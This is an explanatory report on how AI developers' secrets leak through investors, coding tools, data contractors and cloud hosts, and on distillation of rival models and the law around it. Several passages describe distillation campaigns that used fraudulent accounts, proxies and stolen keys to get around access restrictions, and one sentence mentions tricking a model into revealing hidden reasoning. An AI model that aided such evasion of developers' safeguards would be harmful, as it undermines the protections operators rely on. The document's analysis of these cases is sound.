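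OpenAI has tried to limit what investors who also back its competitors can see. Altman has said in sworn testimony that the company could stop sharing confidential information with an investor who actively invested in a competitor, according to Techzine, which describes such terms as standard in the sector. Investors can still fund a competitor, but they risk losing access to that information. OpenAI can't take back what they have already learned, and the scope of the restriction depends on what "actively" means. An investor that takes a seat on a competitor's board would clearly count, but it is less clear whether one that only provides money would, even though it may still talk regularly to the competitor's managers.

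Standard American venture contracts similarly let a company withhold information from competitors, but they often don't count a financial investor as a competitor, even if it owns part of one. A fund that has invested in both rivals may promise that different partners will handle the two investments and not share files. Outsiders can't check whether the fund keeps this promise, and the partners still discuss its largest investments together.

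A fund that invests in rival developers doesn't necessarily gain by passing secrets between them. Suppose it owns 1% of one developer and 3% of another, and a leak moves $1 billion of value from the first to the second. The fund gains $20 million overall. With equal stakes it would gain nothing, and in either case it would risk the reputation it needs for future deals. Careless remarks are probably a greater danger than deliberate leaks. An investor who has seen one developer's forecasts would find it hard to ignore them when advising another on prices.

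When investment talks fail, a start-up may already have described its plans to a venture capital firm that later backs its competitor. These firms commonly refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement before hearing a pitch, because they hear many similar pitches and don't want one to expose them to a lawsuit over another. Leading developers have enough bargaining power to insist on an agreement, and they can let investors try a model without explaining how they trained it.

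When a company lists its shares on the stock market, private investors' special rights to information usually end, and the company has to publish much of what only those investors could see before. Every competitor could read in Anthropic's October 2026 filing how much it had committed to spend with Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

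## What can rivals learn through shared suppliers, customers and hosts?

An investor may see a developer's accounts every few months, but suppliers and large customers handle its information every day. Their contracts normally require them to keep it confidential. The risk grows when a competitor buys one of these companies, because the staff who hold the developer's files then report to that competitor. Since 2025, companies that build their own AI models have bought, tried to buy or taken a large stake in two coding tools, a data contractor and the best-known website for sharing models.

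### Coding tools

A coding tool such as Cursor sends a programmer's request and the relevant code to an AI model, then shows the programmer the answer. Depending on the user's privacy settings, the company behind the tool can record the request, the answer and whether the programmer kept it. Over millions of requests, these records show which tasks each model does well, where it fails and what it costs to run. They also contain answers that a competitor could train on. Developers sometimes also let such companies test a model before launch, so the tool's staff may know about it weeks ahead, though they never see the weights.

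Cursor sold access to several developers' models while working more closely with one of them, xAI. In April 2026, xAI's parent, SpaceX, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by June the two companies had been training a model together for months. They released it in July as Grok 4.5.

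SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Cursor could keep the existing models until then but would not get Astra, OpenAI's next model. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms by training on the answers of OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of leaking anything.

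According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, answered that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic.

The cut-off never took effect, because OpenAI extended access when the deadline came. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs, and credited "important technical progress" by both teams. It didn't describe the protections, so outsiders can't judge how much they would prevent.

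Anthropic had acted faster in a similar case a year earlier. In June 2025, days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said his company had "wanted to pay them for the full capacity", according to The American Bazaar.

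The takeover collapsed in July 2025. Google hired Mohan and some of his researchers, and Cognition, another coding start-up, bought the rest of the company. Cognition then said that Windsurf had full access to Claude again.

### Data contractors

A data contractor hires people to write examples, solve problems and grade a model's answers. It can learn more about a developer's plans than the supplier of a coding tool can, because the developer has to explain what it wants. Grading instructions set out what counts as a good answer, which is part of the reward design that developers try to keep secret. A request for problems that the current model gets wrong shows where the model is weak, and a sudden request for several hundred tax lawyers suggests that the developer wants its next model to do tax work. Large contractors work for several competing developers at once, and their thousands of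 freelancers may move from one client's project to another's.

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, then one of the largest of these contractors. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory and kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale promised to remain independent and not to share other customers' information with Meta.

Several customers didn't wait to see whether Scale would keep the promise. Reuters reported that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, was preparing to move the work elsewhere. OpenAI said it was also ending its work with Scale, though it had begun to reduce that work before the deal. Nobody had shown that Meta had received any customer's confidential information. Leaving could protect only a customer's future projects, because Scale's staff, and Wang, who was now at Meta, already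 knew about the old ones.

Later that month Business Insider found that Scale had kept thousands of pages of project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential. A competitor with the links could have read them without owning any part of Scale.

Mercor, another data contractor, gained business as developers left Scale. At the end of March 2026, it confirmed a security breach. Attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source program many companies use to connect their software to AI models, and Mercor was among the companies affected. A hacking group claimed to have taken several terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether the attackers had obtained its training data. Neither company said at the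 time that a competing developer had the files.

A developer that moves from Scale to Mercor because it distrusts Meta can still lose information if a hacker breaks into Mercor. Using several contractors limits what any one of them can reveal, but it also gives attackers more targets.

### Test contractors

Developers also pay outside firms to test models before launch, for example by trying to make them break their own rules. These firms usually query the model on the developer's servers, so they can't copy the weights, but they learn what an unreleased model can do, where its safeguards fail and roughly when it will come out. This information is valuable until the model launches, as OpenAI's ten months of secrecy about o1 suggest. If a firm tests two competing models in the same month and seems unimpressed by one, that model's developer could infer that its rival is further ahead.

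### When a competitor holds the weights

A cloud host has the most complete access of any partner. Its chips need the weights to run a model, and it usually owns the building, the network and the machines. Anthropic relies on Google and Amazon to host its models even though both build competing ones. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for selling access to models, Amazon copies each outside developer's model into accounts that Amazon runs and the developer can't enter. Amazon does this to keep customers' prompts from the developer, but it also means the developer can't inspect Amazon's copy of its model.

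A host has strong reasons not to abuse its access. If a tenth of the $114.5 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Google is profit, Google would risk about $11.5 billion by stealing from Anthropic. A theft that saved Google two months, worth $1 billion in the earlier example, would not be worth the risk if the chance of losing the contract were above 9%. Google would also risk its other cloud customers and the value of its own shares in Anthropic. These reasons may not deter a single employee. Linwei Ding copied files from Google itself, and a cloud company's staff could do the same to a customer.

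The host can learn a good deal without opening a file. Suppose it sees a customer use 100,000 chips continuously for 90 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40% of that:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is a fair estimate of the size of a training run, and the end date suggests when to expect the model. The host's data centre planners need most of these figures, so a competitor's host can hardly avoid having them.

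Microsoft has a contractual right to much of what a competitor might otherwise have to steal from OpenAI. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also has rights to the confidential research methods behind OpenAI's models until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. The terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. In April 2026 the two companies made Microsoft's licence to the models and products non-exclusive.

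A company with rights to another developer's method may still struggle to get an explanation of it. The Information reported in March 2025 that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had complained that OpenAI was not giving his staff documentation on how o1 worked. Microsoft's rights also affected OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf. According to press reports, the deal failed partly because OpenAI didn't want those rights to give Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology.

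Developers use Hugging Face mainly to publish open-weight models, which have no secret weights to protect. In September 2026 Nvidia, which makes its own models as well as chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face and promised to keep it open and independent. The information at risk is in private storage areas, where companies keep unfinished models or upload models shortly before release, and in records of who downloads what. Other chip makers may have more to lose than model developers, because Hugging Face's engineers adapt software to chips from AMD, Google and Amazon, sometimes before those chips go on sale. Nvidia's promise would be easier to believe if outsiders could check that its chip and model teams have no access to this information.

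### What encryption, logs and contracts can prevent

Encryption works well for stored files and for data moving between buildings. If the developer keeps the key, a thief who takes a disk from the host's data centre gets nothing useful. The weakness is that ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights before calculating with them. Confidential computing, a newer technique, keeps the data encrypted in the machine's main memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the hardware. The developer releases the key to the weights only after the machine has proved, using a key built into the chip, that it is running the approved software.

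This should stop a curious administrator, but the developer still has to trust whoever made the chip. Anthropic runs Claude partly on chips that Google and Amazon designed, so the competitor hosting the model also designed the hardware that is supposed to keep that competitor out. Encryption also doesn't hide how many chips a customer uses or for how long. It does little to protect material from a data contractor or a coding tool, because the contractor's staff or the tool's software has to read the material to do the work.

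Access logs record who opened which file and when, but not what that person remembered or repeated. They deter employees who know they will be asked about the files they opened, and they would be valuable evidence in court. But the host usually runs the logging system, so a developer that distrusts its host needs its own copy of each entry as it is made.

Contracts can add protections that technology can't provide. They can limit how a partner uses information, require separate teams for competing customers and oblige the partner to report a breach. They can also let a developer leave when the partner changes hands, as OpenAI's agreement with Cursor did for a limited time. However, OpenAI could use this right only once control changed, and by then Cursor had been working closely with SpaceX for four months. A better clause would have applied from the day the joint work began.

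### Protection or ordinary competition?

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code compete with Cursor and Windsurf, so each developer could expect some customers to switch if it made a competing tool worse. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described model access as a competitive instrument and concluded that OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor strengthened Codex. American law generally lets a company refuse to supply a competitor, so neither developer needed a security reason, though such a reason sounds better to customers than a commercial one.

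The two motives predict different behaviour:

| What to check | Protecting secrets | Competing for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cut-off close the route? | The developer also closes other ways for the tool to collect the same answers | The developer leaves them open, since they cost it few sales |
| Are partners with the same access treated alike? | Yes, whether or not they compete with it | Only those that compete with it lose access |
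| Would safeguards be enough? | The developer restores access once it can check how the partner uses its models | It refuses, or mainly wants a better price |
| What set off the decision? | A breach, a suspicious pattern of use or a new owner with a bad record | A product launch or a loss of market share |

Anthropic's decision to cut Windsurf's supply of Claude looks mostly like competition. Kaplan's stated objection was to selling to a rival, and Anthropic did not allege a breach or wait for OpenAI to own the company. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep Claude's answers away from OpenAI. That is plausible, and the return of access after the deal collapsed fits either motive. The shortage of capacity was probably real, but it doesn't explain why Windsurf in particular lost its supply that week. *Access Revoked*, a newsletter post from AI Central, says Anthropic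 was enforcing its ban on using its models to build competing AI systems, which doesn't match what Kaplan said. That description better fits August 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI after finding that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal tests before a major launch.

OpenAI had a better case against Cursor's new owner, since Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also restored access after it got new protections, even though a competitor still owned Cursor, which is hard to explain if its only aim was to weaken Cursor. But the original plan would have left a large gap, because programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own access keys, and the answers would still have appeared inside software that SpaceX owned. OpenAI also gave the longest notice its contract allowed. That was considerate to programmers, but it was odd if OpenAI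 feared that SpaceX was copying its models' answers.

Anthropic's reaction also makes the danger look smaller. It competes with xAI too, and its models were exposed to Cursor in the same way, but it promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor that same day. Anthropic may have had more to lose by leaving. It also buys computing capacity from SpaceX, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms. OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's traffic, so it risked little by threatening to leave, and it ended up with a contract that it says is stronger. Most likely, OpenAI had a real grievance over its terms of service and used the change of owner to bargain.

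The text of the December agreement would help test this. If it lets OpenAI audit what SpaceX stores and bars xAI's training teams from using that data, protection was a large part of the aim, but if it mostly concerns prices and sales of Astra, the dispute was commercial. Internal messages from August would be better evidence, particularly if they show whether OpenAI's security staff or its Codex sales team first proposed the cut-off.

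## Is it unlawful to train on a rival's answers?

A competitor that obtains a coding tool's records can use them for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American law doesn't forbid distillation outright, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Whether a company may distil a rival's model depends mostly on how it got the answers and what it agreed to beforehand.

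### From prompts to a trained student

Suppose a developer wants its model (the student) to fix software bugs as well as a rival's model (the teacher) does.

1. The developer writes 50,000 prompts, each with a faulty program and a request to repair it.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It runs the repaired programs and discards those that still fail, which leaves perhaps 40,000 pairs of prompt and answer.
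4. It trains the student on the pairs.

In the last step, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total of this quantity over all the answers:

loss per token = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's actual next token)

The loss is 2.3 if the student gave that token a 10% chance, and 0.1 if it gave a 90% chance. After enough examples, the student can repair similar programs it has never seen.

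The student learns how the teacher behaves on prompts like those in the set, including any mistakes that the developer didn't filter out. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, training data or record of failed experiments. Unlike someone who steals the weights, a distiller gets an imitation, and needs a decent model and plenty of chips to start with.

The set of a rival's answers used to train a model can be small. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times and based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

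A teacher model can also write exercises for the student model or grade its attempts. Grading may be more valuable than answers because it lets the distiller copy and use the teacher's judgement of what good work is.

### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with it. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company gave this breakdown:

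| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence specific to that company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, harmless answers to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

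MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, which were based partly on internet addresses and, in some cases, on information from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic also said that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

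Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for export controls that would limit their supply of chips. It described its evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, and no court has tested them. The exchange totals are also less certain than the companies' identities. Anthropic says the companies bought access through proxy services, which resell Claude in places where it isn't on sale and mix different customers' requests together. Its follow-up, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), reported that some accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Some exchanges could therefore have been attributed to the wrong company.

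The three companies don't appear to have answered the February accusation in public, but the Chinese government has responded to similar American claims. Its embassy called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in April. In July Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, according to an American official quoted by Reuters.

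Others have since made similar accusations. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect its models' answers and get around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts against Gemini. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of similar campaigns. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data, but they probably had other sources too, because StepFun is not among the seven companies in Anthropic's September report.

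The numbers in that report were much higher. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

Developers look for distillation mainly in patterns across many prompts, because a single prompt usually seems harmless. They watch for very large volumes of prompts on a narrow subject, repetitive wording and accounts that act together. Anthropic also asks some users to prove their identity and shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started sharing what they find, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

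### How much the student gains

The clearest independent figure comes from a study published in July 2026. A small DeepSeek model scored 14.6% on a mathematics test before training on 800,000 examples from a more advanced model, and 45.8% afterwards, according to Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, a Swedish report based on an article in The Economist. The gain is large, but mathematics suits the method because a developer can easily check the answers. A small model also has the most to learn from a better one, so the result doesn't show that a nearly frontier-level model would gain as much.

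Distillation is also cheap. If each of those 800,000 answers were 5,000 tokens long and the teacher's owner charged $25 per million tokens, the whole set would cost $100,000, or 0.02% of the $500 million that a month's lead was worth in the earlier example.

Realtid also relays an estimate that Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones and that the gap could be nearly twice as large without distillation. If so, distillation saves Chinese developers almost three to six months. Outsiders cannot check this by rerunning the Chinese research without the American answers, and people close to the matter disagree. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security,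 which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit and that it probably varies with the skill being copied and the company copying it. Anthropic, which is the accuser, found in its own research that fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected produced a significant gain.

There may be a limit to how much a rival can gain from distillation. American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from about 5% in early 2024, and a rival can't easily extract everything this training produces. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has reportedly warned that distillation can bring a company close to the frontier but not necessarily any further. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned, in discussing their own work, that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

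Anthropic's defences may now be providing a better test of how much distillation matters. The company says they have cut the collection of Claude's answers by 90% to 99%, though it isn't sure this will last. If it does, and if distillation matters as much as the US government believes, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year. They might not if their developers already have enough answers stored or can buy more from somebody else.

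### Copyright doesn't cover the answers

American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Tiwari, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, concludes that the answers a distiller collects therefore have no copyright protection. A person who heavily edits an answer may own the edited parts, but is usually a customer rather than the developer.

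Even if the answers had an owner, a distiller could argue fair use, as AI companies do when they train on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a judge found that training Claude on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. A distiller would have a weaker case than Anthropic did, because its product competes directly with the model it learned from.

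### Trade secrets and the 43 million insurance quotes

A developer can't easily claim that an answer is secret after sending it to a customer. The best precedent for claiming secrecy anyway is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the south-eastern United States, decided in 2020 and again in 2024. Compulife let the public look up life insurance quotes on its website. Competitors hired a hacker, who used software to collect 43 million quotes, and then built their own service.

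The court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret even though anyone could see any single quote. It reasoned that the public had implicit permission to take as many quotes as a human could, and that using a bot to take far more could be improper. In 2024 it confirmed that the scraping was improper, and repeated that conduct can be improper without breaking any other law.

Distillation resembles the scraping of Compulife's database in scale. But Compulife's competitors took a large part of the database itself, while a distiller only samples the model's output and never obtains the weights. A developer also expressly sells the right to send prompts, often by the million, whereas Compulife's website gave only implicit permission. Tiwari adds that, according to the 2024 court, the scrapers couldn't have succeeded without copying the order of Compulife's copyrighted code. The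 decision doesn't bind the federal courts in California, where most American frontier developers would probably sue. And the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering, which a distiller would certainly claim to be doing.

A distiller's use of false accounts strengthens the developer's case, because the act counts misrepresentation as an improper means. The developer must still identify a secret that the distiller took. The best candidate may be the full reasoning its model produces before answering, if customers see only a summary. Someone who tricks the model into revealing the rest has obtained something the developer tried to hide. A defendant would reply, as with system prompts, that the developer guarded the reasoning poorly.

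### Broken promises and locked doors

A breach of contract is easier to show. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, though OpenAI allows some exceptions. Anthropic's February accusation was about breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, not trade secrets.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a proxy service opened the account, the developer has a clear claim against the service but must prove that the service was acting for the rival. The developer must then show how much the breach cost it, and contract law rarely allows punitive damages.

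The distiller might also argue that a private contract can't create something like a copyright where Congress provided none. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed claims by X, Musk's social media company, against the data firm Bright Data partly for this reason. That case involved collecting public posts, so the argument may be weaker for a paying customer of a private service.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the act by looking up a licence plate for money, because he was allowed to use the database. By the same reasoning, a competitor with a valid paid account probably has authorised access even if it intends to break the terms of service.

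The companies Anthropic described were not in that position. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and says proxy services used stolen login details and access keys to supply it there. Using a stolen key looks much more like breaking in. So does returning under a new name after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had broken the act by continuing to access Facebook's site after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. Just Security considers the CFAA a more direct fit than trade secret law for this reason, but expects prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against anyone in China.

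American law therefore protects developers fairly well against a distiller that lies or uses stolen credentials, but much less well against one that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and quietly breaks its promise not to train on the answers. For example, OpenAI's clearest claim against xAI, which has admitted training on answers from OpenAI's models, would be for breach of contract.

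### Buying somebody else's conversations

A developer can avoid most of these claims by never contacting the rival's model. Many people use Claude through another company's app or routing service, which may keep a copy of the answers. If that company sells the copies, a developer can train on them without ever having had an account.

Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors that had obtained them from intermediaries. It alleges that MiniMax went further and set up its own proxy service, offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. Anthropic's case against the service is partly an inference from which models it sold.

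| Claim | Against a rival that used false accounts | Against a rival that bought logs |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Weak, because the answers have no human author | Equally weak |
| Trade secret | Arguable, given the deception and the scale | Weaker, because the buyer must have known or had reason to know of any wrongdoing |
| Contract | Strong if the developer can prove who was behind the accounts | Usually none, since the buyer agreed to nothing |
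| Computer access | Good for stolen keys and for returns after a ban | Usually none, since the buyer never used the developer's computers |

The developer could still sue the seller, or argue that the buyer knowingly induced the seller to break its contract. But it first has to find out about the sale. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the original users may be legitimate, so their traffic gives the developer little to detect.

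Those users may have better claims than the developer. Anthropic says proxy operators often save conversations without the users' knowledge, and that some of the material it saw passing between Chinese companies and Claude included names, email addresses and company data. Privacy law protects such information whether or not anyone owns the answers around it. A contract that bars an app from keeping or selling conversations would also protect both users and developer, provided that someone checks that the app complies.

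### The bills in Congress

As of November 2026, Congress had not passed any of the three bills that deal directly with distillation.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | 15 April 2026 | Order an assessment, publish a list of offenders and authorise sanctions and export restrictions | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April; the full House had not passed it |
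| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | August 2026 | Target large-scale distillation by foreign entities of concern | Before the Senate Banking Committee |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | 22 October 2026 | Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards with industry | Before the House Science Committee |

The committee's vote on H.R. 8283 was unanimous (Center for Data Innovation, 2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Bill Huizenga, also filed it in June as a proposed amendment to a larger bill. In early December, leaders in Congress approved adding three other China measures to the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). All three concern chips or chipmaking equipment. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. A sponsor would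 then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The AI Cyber Defense Act is the mildest of the three. It would require NIST to start working with industry within 180 days of enactment and to publish the standards within a year of finalizing them, but MeriTalk notes that the bill sets no separate deadline for developing them. An agreed definition would still be useful, because developers, officials and Chinese regulators are arguing over a word that covers both ordinary engineering and fraud.

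H.R. 8283 would have more force and would let the government act without winning a trade secret case. The Commerce Department can already restrict exports to a foreign company if it has "reasonable cause to believe", on specific facts, that the company acted against American security interests. That standard is much lower than a court's, so a company could be put on a public list largely because of a competitor's private records. The bill would be fairer if it gave the accused company a real chance to answer the evidence. The Center for Data Innovation supports action but wants changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research.

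Neither H.R. 8283 nor the BLADE Act covers one American company distilling another's model. Tiwari proposes a federal law against systematic, large-scale extraction meant to replicate a competitor's model, with exceptions for research and fair product comparisons. Such a law would be hard to draft because a limit based on volume would either miss careful distillers or catch innocent customers. The Shanghai project needed only about 5,000 answers, and a busy business customer may collect more than that in an afternoon. A court would therefore have to rely on evidence of the distiller's purpose.

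### Who took from whom first

American developers trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. Musk responded to Anthropic's February post by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". The charge has some basis, since the judge in *Bartz* found that Anthropic had kept pirated books, though Musk's own company is open to similar criticism. Authors have a stronger legal claim than AI developers do, because books have human authors and a model's answers don't.

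American companies also use Chinese models' answers. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. This differs from what Anthropic alleges, because Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights for others to use and nobody needs a false account to run it. If Moonshot did train Kimi on Claude's answers, Inkling may have learned something from Claude indirectly, without anyone at Thinking Machines doing anything wrong.

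In response to the charge of double standards, Just Security argues that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past deliberate restrictions, while authors can sue American developers in American courts. It adds that the US government has a security interest in keeping these capabilities out of China's military, however the developers behaved. The point about fraud is a good one, but it is an objection to the false accounts and stolen keys, not to the training. The security argument may justify sanctions, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fairness or help OpenAI against xAI.

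## How can anyone prove that a secret was used, and what does a lawsuit expose?

A developer can detect distillation partly from its own records, because the rival has to send prompts to the developer's model. The developer has no such records when a rival uses a stolen training method, and the rival's finished model is a file of numbers that many methods could have produced. If that model is better at mathematics than the rival's previous one, the reason might be a stolen reward design, better data, more chips or an idea that several companies had at once.

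Any proof that a secret was used is in the rival's code, experiment logs and internal messages. In the United States, the owner can get these through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and testimony. But the owner needs some evidence before the case can reach discovery, and xAI's suit against OpenAI twice failed to meet that requirement.

### What each kind of record can show

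File-transfer logs are usually the owner's first evidence, because they are on its own computers. They can show that an engineer copied 3,000 files to a personal drive two days before resigning, but not what happened to the files afterwards.

Experts can disagree even when they can examine the suspect's own devices. Apple's expert concluded that Chang Liu, one of the former employees it sued, had used a secret Apple file in March 2026. The defendants' expert found no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Both could be right, since a person can open a file without giving it to a chatbot.

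If the owner gets access to the rival's code, comparing it with their own can provide stronger evidence. Software can find matching structure even after someone has renamed every variable, and a bug or misspelt comment that appears in both versions is hard to explain as coincidence. The expert first has to exclude the open-source code that both companies use. AI coding assistants probably make innocent matches more common too, because two engineers who ask the same assistant for the same function may get nearly the same code.

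For a training method, the best evidence is probably the rival's training logs, which record the settings, data and results of each run. A team that works out a method for itself normally has failed attempts in its logs. If the first runs already use the working method, and they began a week after a researcher arrived from a competitor, there is reason to suspect copying, though the team may have guessed well or read about the idea in a paper.

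Suppose both companies use the same unusual setting. A developer that had copied the method would have that setting 80% of the time, say, and one that hadn't would have it 2% of the time. If a juror starts out thinking there is a 5% chance of copying, then:

odds after the match = (5 ÷ 95) × (80 ÷ 2) ≈ 2.1

That is a probability of about 68%, which would be enough in a civil case, where the owner only has to show that its account is more likely than not. But if the owner's expert compared 200 settings and picked out the matches, about four would match by chance. The match is much stronger evidence if the owner named the setting before seeing the rival's logs.

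An owner can also plant marker text, such as an invented sentence, in its documents or datasets. If a rival's model can complete the sentence, the material must have reached its training data somehow. But models don't reliably memorise text that appears only a few times in their training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted invented sentences in the training data of a small model. They couldn't detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. Longer ones repeated 1,000 times gave a detection score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Developers routinely delete repeated text before training, which would remove most of the copies. Markers probably work better in stolen code and documents, because an investigator can search a rival's files for the exact words.

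### Tests on the finished model

Researchers have had more success with the narrower question of whether one model descends from another model's weights. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that a model memorizes what it saw late in training slightly better than what it saw early. If the owner shuffled its training data into a random order and recorded that order, it can measure the probability the suspect model assigns to texts from the data and check whether those probabilities follow the order. An unrelated model could match the order only by chance, so the owner can calculate how often the test would implicate an innocent developer.

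They tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the match was so close that an unrelated model would produce it at most about once in 100 million tests. However, the owner needs the suspect model's probabilities for particular texts, which many commercial services don't reveal. With only the model's ordinary answers, the test took several hundred thousand tokens. A few hundred were enough if the owner repeated the last part of its own training several times, with the data in a different order each time. Repeating the last 1% of a $500 million training run, for example, would cost about $5 million each time.

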